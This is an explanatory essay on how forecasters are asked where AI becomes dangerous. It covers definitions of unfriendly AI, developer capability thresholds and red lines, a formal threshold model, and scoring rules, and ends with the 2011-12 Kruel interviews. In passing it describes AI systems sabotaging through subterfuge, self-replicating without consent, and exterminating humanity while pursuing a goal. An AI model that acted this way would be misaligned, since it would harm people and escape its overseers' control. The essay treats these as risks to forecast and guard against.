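# Asking forecasters how capable an AI system can become before it is dangerous

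## The question and the words it uses

Unfriendly AI is an artificial intelligence system whose goals or behaviour would seriously harm humanity if it had the power to act on them. Machine learning is the method of training software on data instead of writing its rules by hand. People who fear unfriendly AI generally expect the danger to start at some point in the progress of machine learning beyond chess programs and spam filters, but they disagree about where that point lies. Forecasters are therefore asked, in various forms, how far machine learning can advance before a system counts as unfriendly AI.

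Since 2011, interviewers, survey researchers, forecasting organisations and AI companies have asked people versions of this question and sought numerical answers. The answers differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because the same short wording can lead two people to imagine quite different machines.

### Where the term comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "Friendly AI", according to the wiki entry *friendly artificial intelligence* on LessWrong, a discussion site he later founded. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), an introductory article from May of that year, describes it as AI whose actions are on the whole good for humans and humanity, and gives the machines of *The Matrix* and *Terminator* as examples of "unFriendly" AI. Yudkowsky's book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) followed six weeks later with a more exact definition. It applied the term to systems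 advanced enough to be "making real-world plans in pursuit of goals", and called such a system Friendly if its actions benefit humans and do not harm them.

So the idea included a level of capability from the start. A thermostat is neither Friendly nor unFriendly in this sense, since it makes no plans. Yudkowsky meant every system at or above that level, "perhaps far beyond", and he thought that self-improvement and faster hardware might quickly carry AI well past human ability. He therefore barred designers from relying on an AI's limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such measures might work for a while and would then fail completely. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. He classed most forms of unFriendly AI as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "Bang", the sudden extinction of intelligent life from Earth.

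The capital F in "Friendly AI" marks a technical term. As explained on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, a Friendly AI promotes humane values but need not be personable or even sentient. A charming chatbot could therefore be unfriendly in this sense, and an unfriendly system need not hate anyone. Yudkowsky describes a scenario that sceptics like to raise, in which someone sets an AI to work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and it exterminates humanity in the course of turning the whole Solar System into computing hardware. The danger depends on the system's capability as well as its aim, since a pocket calculator with the same aim would be harmless.

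Yudkowsky also ran into the difficulty that forecasters face today. He wrote about what counts as Friendly behaviour, "Ask twenty different futurists, get twenty different answers." The answers differ because each futurist pictures a different AI in a different future. Someone who imagines a system of human ability running a city's traffic lights will give different examples from someone who imagines a superintelligence managing all the matter in a solar system. Yudkowsky's remedy was to let the right behaviour depend on the AI's job. That is a sensible way to define friendliness, but forecasters still don't know which job to picture.

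### Capability, goals and circumstances

The question is slightly wrong if taken literally, because a system does not become unfriendly by becoming more capable. Its aims may be harmful at any level of ability, but its capability affects whether anyone needs to worry about them. An AI that is able to do something also will not necessarily do it, as noted on LessWrong. The danger depends on what the system can do, what it aims at, what access people give it (to networks, money, laboratories, other software), and what safeguards they put in its way.

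Of these, goals cause the most confusion, because the harmful goal may belong to a person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, separates misuse, where a user instructs an AI to cause harm against the developer's wishes, from misalignment, where the AI itself knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. Yudkowsky's unfriendly AI is much closer to misalignment. An AI that helps a terrorist on request does harm without having a hostile aim, and a good part of the forecasting work on dangerous capabilities concerns that case. The paper also treats mistakes as a separate category. Suppose an AI running a power grid causes a blackout by overloading a line that needs repair. This is a mistake if the AI had no information that the line needed repair and misalignment if it knew, so an observer who sees only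 the blackout cannot tell which it was.

The companies that build AI now make similar arguments about safety. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, bases its case about misalignment on several separate claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others concern the models' goals, for instance that severe and pervasive misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely. Still others are that safeguards would probably contain much of the harm a misaligned model might attempt. A reader could reject the claims about goals and still find the conclusion tolerable because of the safeguards, or vice versa.

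In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues that whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei sells AI, so he has reason to think the risk manageable, but the argument doesn't depend on his optimism. If training and safeguards change the risk at all, the level of capability alone cannot determine it.

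A forecaster who states a threshold in terms of capability alone therefore assumes fixed goals and circumstances, usually without stating them. Suppose two forecasters consider a system that breaks into computers as well as the best human hackers. One says it is far past the point of being dangerous, and the other says it is well short of it. The first may be picturing a copy at work inside a large company, where it has passwords and nobody reads its logs, while the second pictures a copy on an isolated machine that answers questions from vetted staff. Each might accept the other's answer for the other's scenario, in which case their forecasts would differ widely even though they hardly disagree about AI.

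Some thresholds do state the circumstances. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it calls "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model at this level can, "with the right tools and access", find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. This definition explicitly assumes generous access. It doesn't mention goals, which suits a company that wants an early warning but also means that a forecast of when a model will reach "Critical" is not a forecast of harm.

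### Beliefs as numbers

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, given as a probability. For example, an engineer who thinks an AI system is somewhat more likely than not to pass a certain hacking test this year might put her credence at 60%.

Elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people to state such beliefs as numbers. For example, a researcher might send twenty virologists the same written question, let them read one another's reasons, and then collect their revised percentages. AI developers use the same word to mean getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Anthropic (2026) uses it in this second sense when it concedes, in the log of its safety policy, that some early tests lacked basic elicitation techniques.

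A conditional forecast is the probability someone gives an outcome, assuming a stated event has happened. For example, an economist might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2040 at 3% overall, but at 20% if AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers by 2030. The gap between the two figures shows how much her worry depends on that advance, which the overall figure alone would not show.

A resolution criterion specifies which observation will settle a forecasting question. For example, a question about AI hacking might resolve "yes" if a named institute reports, before a set date, that a model took over a test network with no human help. Loose wording makes the forecasts much less useful. In February 2026, Anthropic described one of its thresholds in terms of AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers found this ambiguous, and in April Anthropic explained that it meant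 a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not in researchers' productivity. Until then, two people with identical beliefs about AI could honestly have given very different probabilities that a model had crossed the threshold.

A superforecaster is a generalist with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A retired accountant with no training in computing would qualify if she had predicted elections, wars and prices more accurately than nearly everyone else for several years. Such a record is good evidence that a forecaster handles probability carefully. But it can only cover questions that have already resolved, so nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction.

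### Three kinds of line

"Threshold" has several meanings in this field, and people mix them up. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave definitions to the 166 experts in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* before asking for any opinions. The table follows those definitions closely, but its example of a risk threshold is invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold | The probability and severity of harm that someone judges the most one may accept | A regulator tolerates at most a 1-in-100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people |
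| Capability threshold | A level of AI ability at which someone judges a stated harm unacceptably likely unless developers add safeguards | Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026): AI that can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage |
| Red line | A capability that someone judges unacceptable whatever the safeguards | A 2024 statement by Western and Chinese scientists, which Schuett and colleagues reproduce: AI that can replicate or upgrade itself when no human has expressly agreed to this and helped |

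The help in the weapons example is called uplift, meaning how much using AI increases a person's chance of succeeding at a task.

In principle, a capability threshold is derived from a risk threshold. Somebody decides how much risk is tolerable, then estimates what level of capability would produce that much. Forecasters can help with the estimate, but they have no special authority over the decision. Two forecasters who agree about every fact will still choose different capability thresholds if one tolerates more risk than the other. The estimate is also rough. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) calls capability an imperfect proxy for risk. A forecaster who is unsure where the threshold lies can spread her probability over several levels of capability instead of naming one.

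People also use these terms differently. Schuett and colleagues warn that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean the ability alone, while others include the matching safeguards, and that "red line" has no universally accepted definition. One group may also call an ability a red line while another calls it a capability threshold. The 2024 statement by scientists includes a red line against any AI that can autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses. The ability OpenAI reports for Astra sounds close to that, but OpenAI treats it as a capability threshold, meaning the company can release the model once it has stronger safeguards.

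### Who needs the answer, and why beforehand

Developers need an answer to this question because safeguards take time to build. Shah and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole. A company can't wait for such harm to happen, so it has to prepare its defences before it has clear evidence that the dangerous capability exists. Their approach matches each capability threshold to a score on a set of tests, and times the safeguards using forecasts of when a model will reach that score.

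Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its website on 2 December. One of its clauses is close to the original worry about unfriendly AI. It covers systems that people rely on heavily and that combine "extensive access to sensitive assets" with a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". The threshold is reached when such systems could plausibly, "if directed toward this goal", carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The clause therefore combines circumstances (access and reliance) with a capability (subterfuge), and it only supposes the goal. Anthropic recommends that any leading developer at that point make a strong argument that its systems will not commit such sabotage. It promises to report on its own models' abilities, tendencies and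 monitoring, and it expects but does not guarantee that it will meet the same standard.

That clause does not define "plausible" or "substantially" numerically. Anthropic also admits that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. Somebody therefore has to judge, and an elicitation is one way to make the judgement explicit.

Sometimes the judgement is itself a forecast. Another clause in the policy covers AI that speeds up AI research, and the company can invoke it based on progress it observes or expects. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of anything it had observed in current models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released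 model did not meet the threshold, while calling that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the declaration was based on expected progress. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models later that month so that safety measures could keep up.

Governments have taken on the same problem. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Raman and colleagues, 16 AI companies agreed to define the thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards, and 27 nations and the European Union said they intended to do the same. The companies' text allows thresholds based on capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a system. It also says that people should be able to assess whether a model has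 breached them, which in effect calls for a resolution criterion. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes company policies as a foundation for three laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Legislators who build on these policies are relying on documents that are still being revised. In August 2026, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework that contains its "Critical" level (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), so a forecast about that level needs to name the version it refers to. By the start of December, the company was also calling for shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with developers showing at each stage that their safeguards are adequate. As summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*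 (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact threshold.

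## How to write a belief about a danger threshold as numbers

Let c be a level on any scale of AI capability, and let T be the unknown danger threshold. A forecaster's threshold distribution is the function F, where F(c) is her probability that T is at or below c. F is close to 0 for chess programs and rises with c, since a more capable system has passed more of the possible values of T. If she suspects that no level of capability is dangerous, F levels off below 1.

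Passing T need not end in disaster. Let p be her probability that a catastrophe follows once a system has passed T, and suppose that systems below T carry no such risk. Her probability of catastrophe from a system at level c is then

risk at c = p × F(c)

If she thinks there is a 30% chance that a system has passed the threshold, and a 50% chance (p) of catastrophe if it has, her estimate of the risk is 15%. Repeating the calculation for every capability level c gives her risk curve. (Experts in biosecurity and cybersecurity have since estimated points on such curves for epidemics and computer attacks.) Goals, access and safeguards can all affect p, so a company that improves its monitoring may lower the risk at c without changing the threshold T.

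### Getting a curve from a few answers

Nobody can state F at every point, so researchers ask for a few points and draw a curve through them. They can fix the capability and ask for a probability, or fix the probability and ask for the capability. Real respondents give different curves depending on the method, though a perfectly consistent forecaster would not. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that used both methods for dates. Some respondents gave the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer was 20 years away. Others gave the probability that this would happen within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Questions about danger thresholds could easily have the same problem.

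Fitting a curve adds more distortion. Earlier analysts of the survey had fitted each person's three answers with a Gamma distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers and so generally can't pass through all three points. One respondent had given a 90% chance by a date 150 years away, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. Errors at the edge of the curve do little harm to someone who only wants a middle estimate, but they matter much more for danger thresholds, because a cautious developer acts on the low end.

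Combining several people's curves raises a similar difficulty. Suppose nine forecasters put no probability on T being at or below some level, and a tenth puts 10% there. The mean is 1% and the median is 0%. A developer that tolerates anything under 1% would stop at that level if it used the mean and continue if it used the median. Adamczewski chose the median for the dates, but had very low confidence that it was better than the mean.

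### Two forecasters who both say 10%

Ines thinks there is a 50% chance that T is at or below c, and a 20% chance of catastrophe once a system has passed T. Marek thinks there is only a 10% chance that T is at or below c, but he is certain that passing T brings catastrophe. Both therefore put the risk from a system at level c at 10%.

Now a developer runs a system at c and no harm follows. Each forecaster should revise F(c) by Bayes' rule:

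new F(c) = F(c) × (1 − p) / (1 − p × F(c))

The numerator is the probability that the system passed the threshold and nothing happened. The denominator is the total probability that nothing happened, whether or not the system passed the threshold. For Ines this gives 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.9, or 0.44. She still sees a nearly even chance that the system has passed the threshold and that luck or good safeguards prevented a disaster. For Marek it gives 0, so he is now sure that the system has not passed the threshold.

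They will therefore disagree about the next system. Suppose each of them had originally put a further 20% on T lying between c and that system's level. Marek's risk for it is now 0.2 / 0.9, or 22%. Ines thinks there is a 67% chance that the new system is past the threshold. If every system past T brings a fresh 20% chance of catastrophe, her risk is 13%. If her 20% is instead the chance that passing T is ever fatal, the harmless run at c is much more reassuring, and her risk is only 4%.

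One conditional forecast is therefore not enough to tell where someone puts the threshold, because 10% fits any p and F(c) that multiply to 0.1. Two forecasts at different levels show how F changes between them. If someone says 10% at c and 20% at a higher level, her F has doubled, whatever her p. If she is sure that T lies somewhere on the scale, her risk for an arbitrarily capable system is p, so an interviewer could ask for that figure and divide her other forecasts by it to get F. This assumes that p is the same at every level, which is doubtful, since a system far beyond T is presumably harder to survive than one just past it.

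### Where to stop

Suppose a developer must choose one level of capability at which to stop. Stopping below T forgoes benefits, with a loss of C_early for each unit of capability short of T. Stopping above T causes a loss of C_late for each unit beyond T.

Consider raising the stopping level by one small unit. With probability 1 − F(c), the threshold is still ahead and the move saves C_early. With probability F(c), the threshold is already behind and the move costs another C_late. The developer should continue while the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, and stop at the level c* where the two are equal:

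C_early × (1 − F(c*)) = C_late × F(c*)

This rearranges to

F(c*) = C_early / (C_early + C_late)

If each unit of overshoot is 99 times as bad as each unit of stopping early, F(c*) is 1/100. The developer should then stop at the 1st percentile of the threshold distribution, where it is still 99% sure that the threshold is higher.

An invented example shows how cautious this is. A forecaster measures capability by the length of the tasks a system can do, in hours of a skilled person's work. Her median for T is 100 hours, and her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, with a standard deviation of one power of ten. So she puts about two-thirds of her probability between 10 and 1,000 hours. The 1st percentile of a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the median, so c* is 100 hours divided by 10^2.33, or about half an hour.

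The table gives c* for other costs and other degrees of uncertainty, always with a median of 100 hours.

| Cost of overshooting to cost of stopping early | Standard deviation of half a power of ten | One power of ten | Two powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 9 to 1 | 23 hours | 5 hours | 16 minutes |
| 99 to 1 | 7 hours | 28 minutes | 8 seconds |

So three forecasters with the same best guess would tell the most cautious developer to stop at 7 hours, at 28 minutes or at 8 seconds. The best guess matters far less than the low tail of the distribution, where forecasters have the least evidence.

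Real systems passed the half-hour mark some time ago. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses task length as its scale. Its staff estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). The model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve gives it an even chance. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported in March that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The invented forecaster would put an 18% probability on T being at or below 12 hours, but 10% for 5.3 hours and 43% for 66 hours. So even a forecaster with an exact threshold distribution may not know her own F for a particular system. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model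 capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models were becoming harder to measure.

The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold steps. If the limit were 30 minutes, a system that could manage 3-minute tasks might reach it with very little further progress, and the developer would get hardly any warning.

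The stopping rule also assumes that harm grows steadily with the overshoot, but human extinction doesn't get twice as bad if a system is twice as far past T. *Learning with Abandonment* (2018) treats the case in which crossing a hidden threshold ends everything, and proves that the best policy is to choose one level and stay there. If a developer climbs step by step, its chance of surviving through any step is the chance that T lies above c, the highest level so far, which is 1 − F(c). The expected benefit of each step is the benefit of running at that level times 1 − F(c), so the level that maximizes this product is the best choice at every step. Climbing slowly doesn't help, because the developer gets no warning before it crosses T.

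Milder thresholds are harder to analyze. In *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025), a decision-maker draws down reserves, and passing a hidden tipping point leaves her with a worse version of the same problem. She may then find that she should have waited, and a best policy can't be assumed to exist.

### A cliff or a slope

If there is a threshold T, there is no danger below it and a great deal above it. Other people expect each gain in capability to make catastrophe a little more likely. A forecaster's risk curve cannot show which view she holds, because someone who believes in a threshold but is unsure where it is will also draw a smooth curve.

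Suppose two forecasters both put the risk from a system at c at 10%. The first believes in a cliff past which every system causes a catastrophe, and gives a 10% chance that c is past it. The second believes in a slope on which each system at c has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If ten companies each run such a system, the first forecaster still puts the risk of at least one catastrophe at 10%, because either all ten systems are past the cliff or none of them is. The second puts it at 65%, because the chance that all ten turn out harmless is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. If no catastrophe happens, the first forecaster lowers her estimate for systems at c to zero, while the second has no reason to change hers for the next system.

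Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, questioned Yudkowsky about the shape of the threshold in September 2021. Tallinn described Yudkowsky's view as a pit, in which an AI that gets close enough to general intelligence is bound to keep improving, catastrophically. Yudkowsky replied that this was very probable for an AI that got "high enough", which need not be far above human level and might be below it. He thought a mind like the mathematician John von Neumann's, able to read its own source code and test altered copies of itself, could very likely keep improving in this way. He was less sure the further an AI was below that level. In the notation used here, his F is close to 1 well above von Neumann's level and decreases below it.

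Tallinn pointed out that this expressed uncertainty about the edge and gave no reason to rule out a very sharp one. He did see one limit on the sharpness, because humans evolved to the edge and then stayed there for at least ten thousand generations, which would be odd if the smallest further step took a mind over it. He admitted that the comparison had many complications. Yudkowsky thought the best argument for a slower course was that AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, lost one game to the champion Lee Sedol in the match it won.

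They settled on a picture of a slide that leads to an edge and then a fall. Yudkowsky could accept a slide of months or perhaps a couple of years, but he didn't expect the fall to take years. He also complained that "gradual" was too easy to defend, because even if everything went wrong in a single day, a believer in gradual change could say afterwards that the slide had begun in 2011. The complaint applies to both camps, since believers in a cliff can always place it just ahead of the newest system. Either view needs a resolution criterion that fixes the scale and the starting point in advance.

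A similar dispute followed the LessWrong essay *A case for the least forgiving take on alignment*, which argues for a sharp threshold of generality. One reader asked what its author would expect to observe if there were no such threshold. The reader also pointed out that computers have a sharp threshold, the ability to run any program at all, but that extremely simple machines pass it. If intelligence is like that, the threshold may be sharp and AI may already be well past it, which would combine a high F with a low p.

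Developers tend to plan for gradual change. Shah and colleagues assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not make large sudden jumps while inputs such as computing power and research effort grow fairly steadily. They allow that progress could still be very fast in calendar time. The assumption lets a company test its safeguards on one generation of systems before it builds the next. But it covers only how capability responds to inputs. Even if capability grows smoothly, harm could still rise suddenly at some level of capability, as it does at the cliff.

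### Risk if AI reaches a level, and risk because it does

Forecasters often face questions such as "What is the probability of a catastrophe by 2040 if AI reaches level c by 2030?" The gap between that probability and the probability if AI does not reach c can reflect other conditions that affect both AI progress and the risk of catastrophe, so it does not necessarily measure the danger that c creates. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of mask rules during the Covid-19 pandemic. A forecaster who is convinced that masks save lives might still expect more deaths if the government makes them compulsory, because governments are more likely to do so when an epidemic is severe.

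The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AI companies will race one another or take care. She puts the chance of AI reaching c by 2030 at 80% if they race and at 20% if they take care. Her risk of catastrophe depends on both matters:

| | AI does not reach c | AI reaches c |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 15% | 20% |
| Companies take care | 1% | 6% |

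Reaching c adds 5 percentage points in either row. But if she hears that AI has reached c, she will conclude that the companies are probably racing, and her overall estimate of the risk will be 17.2%. If she hears that it hasn't, her estimate will be 3.8%. These conditional forecasts differ by more than 13 points, mostly because of the race. The bias can also be in the opposite direction. If companies build c only after they have strong safeguards, learning that they have built it may lower her estimate.

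A developer deciding whether to build a system at c needs to know how much risk that would add, while a government that learns of such a system needs the conditional forecast to judge how worried to be.

To estimate the causal figure for a policy, Karger and colleagues ask forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect at once while everything else stays the same, and compare that answer with a baseline forecast. The AI version would be "Suppose that a company finishes a system at level c tonight." This removes the clues about racing, but a new capability can't be introduced overnight the way a law can. A system finished tonight would lack the safeguards that people might have built on the way to it, so the answer could overstate the danger of reaching c in the ordinary course of progress.

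### Rewarding honest probabilities

Forecasting tournaments encourage honesty by using a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster her best expected score when she reports the probability she actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

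If a forecaster believes an event has a 10% chance and reports 10%, her expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. If she reports 30% to sound more alarmed, it rises to 0.13. In general, a false report raises the expected penalty by the square of the gap between the report and the belief. A penalty equal to the unsquared gap between the report and the outcome would not work, because she could then lower her expected penalty by reporting 0%.

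The continuous ranked probability score, covered in the review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), extends the same idea to a whole threshold distribution by applying the Brier penalty at every point on the scale and adding up the results. If T turned out to be 40 hours, a forecaster would score worse the more probability she had put on thresholds far from 40. Under a strictly proper rule, someone who has more information and uses it well can also expect a better score (*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, 2026), so a good record is evidence of real knowledge.

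Scoring a forecast requires an outcome, and human extinction would leave nobody to record one. A forecaster can be scored only if people survive. The outcome is then always 0 and her Brier penalty is the square of her forecast, so she does best by reporting 0% whatever she believes. Forecasts of catastrophes that people survive can be scored, but these catastrophes are so rare that the scores would be nearly useless for a long time. If the true chance is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% raises her expected penalty by only about 0.00008.

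As long as nothing has gone wrong, the outcome is only partly known. Statisticians call this right-censoring, and it also happens when a medical trial ends while some patients are still alive. If systems at 12 hours have run without harm and p is close to 1, a forecaster who expected T to be 1 hour looks mistaken, but forecasters who expected 100 hours and 10,000 hours look equally good. If p is lower, the forecaster who expected 1 hour might still be right.

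A warning can also turn out wrong because people heed it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if a forecaster says that a surge of cases is more than 50% likely, and distancing always prevents the surge. If she says 90%, no surge comes, and if she says 20%, it does, so no number she could publish would be correct. A developer that stops at c because of a forecast puts the forecaster in the same position, and critics can afterwards cite the absence of a catastrophe as evidence that she was wrong.

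She can avoid this problem by giving two conditional forecasts, one of a surge without distancing and one of no surge with it. Both can be correct whatever the policymakers do. But Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules still fail in general to reward correct forecasts here, because she can influence which of the two gets tested. For instance, she may be sure that no harm will follow if a developer stops, but unsure what will happen if it continues. She can then get the developer to stop by exaggerating the danger of continuing, and earn a nearly perfect score on the forecast she was sure of. One of their remedies ties her reward partly to how well the decision turns out. That might help with ordinary harms, but nobody would be left to receive the reward or penalty after an extinction.

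In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) measured this distortion by simulating forecasters whose predictions affect the event. The reports with the best expected scores were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points. For yes-or-no questions, they could design scoring rules that make the error arbitrarily small if the forecast has only limited influence, but they proved that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes. The impossibility result applies to a question about where T lies, because a threshold distribution covers many levels of capability.

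### Scoring forecasters on one another's answers

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran some of the best-known forecasting tournaments, but he accepts that they are poorly suited to questions about extinction. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), which he wrote with two co-authors, argues that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and good early indicators are hard to find. Its main proposal is reciprocal scoring, which lets organisers score forecasts without knowing what actually happens. They recruit people with strong records, split them into groups that cannot communicate, and score each person on how closely she predicts the other group's median answer. Each forecaster expects the others to be careful and well informed, so her best guess at their answer should be her best guess at the truth.

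Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions with checkable answers. In June 2021, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as oil prices and Covid-19 cases. The researchers told one group that prizes would go to the best Brier scores, a second (the reciprocal group) that prizes would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a third that winners would be drawn at random. On middle estimates, the reciprocal group did as well as the Brier group, and both beat the third. When the researchers scored all five points of each person's distributions, the reciprocal group still beat the third group but did slightly worse than the Brier group. The five-point comparison is the relevant one for danger thresholds, because a cautious developer cares about the tails.

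The experiment also had an advantage that questions about extinction lack. The superforecasters on the panel were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so predicting the panel well meant moving closer to the truth. Two groups that only predict each other have no such link to real outcomes, and independent groups can agree and still be badly wrong. In a second study, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect American deaths from Covid-19. The teams' rankings of the policies agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. But the forecasters' median for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual count was nearly 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but the toll had reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September.

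Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive can fail. Suppose three people must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They can all do careful research and say 500 million, or they can all say 0 without doing any research. In either case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their approach. Karger and colleagues show that a single participant known to work hard is enough to remove the lazy solution, as long as everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer. That is a lot to assume about unfriendly AI, where careful people have studied the same arguments for years and still disagree.

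A forecaster may also think the other group is biased. If she believes the risk at c is 20% but expects the others to say 4%, the closer her answer is to 4%, the better her expected score. After the Covid-19 study, 7 of the 19 participants who completed an anonymous survey said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs, though they put the average difference at only 15%.

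Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because a forecaster gains nothing from a fact that the other group doesn't have. The suggested solution is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But some of the best evidence about AI thresholds is known only inside a few companies. If each outsider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of learning about an alarming internal test, a team of 50 will miss it 95% of the time, so an employee who has seen the result will score better by forecasting as if she hadn't.

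## Interviews of 2011 and 2012 about "badly done AI"

In June 2011, Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, began emailing researchers a list of questions about the risks of AI and publishing their replies. He had no scoring rule, panel or prize. He told the researchers that he was not a journalist and wanted to estimate "the academic awareness and perception of risks from AI". *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces his email and lists 36 interviewees. Most worked on AI, though the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman also took part. The series ran until 2013, according to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020).

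The interviewees are not a representative sample. Kruel picked people who were famous, who turned up in his searches or whom readers suggested, and some of them refused. One found it too hard to qualify his comments by email, and another's employer forbade such answers.

### What Kruel asked

Three of the questions relate to the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Kruel asked for the probability of "human extinction as a result of badly done AI", and defined "badly done" as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with abilities as broad as a person's.) He asked how likely a human-level AGI was to "self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, within days or in less than five years, if it ran at human speed and had a very fast internet connection. He also asked whether people could think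 of any milestone after which they would expect human-level AI within five years.

A milestone is the closest thing in these interviews to an observable threshold. But it would only show that human-level AI was near, and an interviewee could name one while expecting no harm from human-level AI. Readers need all three of an interviewee's answers to work out where she thinks danger starts.

The earliest version, from June 2011, asked about the chance of "us being wiped out by badly done AI", without a definition or time limit. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber answered "Low for the next few months" in XiXiDu's *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* (2011). Stan Franklin, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, called the probability tiny in XiXiDu's *Q&A with Stan Franklin on risks from AI* (2011), but asked Kruel to warn readers that his answers were "strictly half-baked".

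### A definition that contains part of the answer

Abram Demski, then a doctoral student in computer science, criticized the definition in his 2012 reply. He wrote that, taken literally, it might describe AIs that already existed and had caused little harm. He presumed that Kruel also meant the AI to be roughly human-level. He also complained that the phrase "badly done AI" "pushes around the probability", because an AI that caused no harm would hardly count as badly done.

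A forecaster's answer can easily change with how she reads "badly done", even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she thinks that 1% of human-level AIs without a safety proof would wipe out humanity, and that another 4% would do serious harm short of that. If "badly done" means "not proved safe", her answer is 1%. If it means "seriously harmful", her answer is 20%, because the 1% that would wipe out humanity is a fifth of the 5% that would do serious harm. That 20% is close to p, the chance of catastrophe once a system has passed the danger threshold, and doesn't indicate where the threshold lies.

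Kruel's formal definition avoids this circularity but covers almost any AI. Franklin remarked that proofs occur only in mathematics. If so, no AI acting in the real world could be proven non-dangerous. Donald Loveland, a retired professor who had worked on automated theorem proving, thought that in a sense "all AI is badly done AI". He put the probability of extinction at 95%, but he counted humans eventually evolving into artificial life or being replaced by it. He felt that people were safe from an AI takeover this century.

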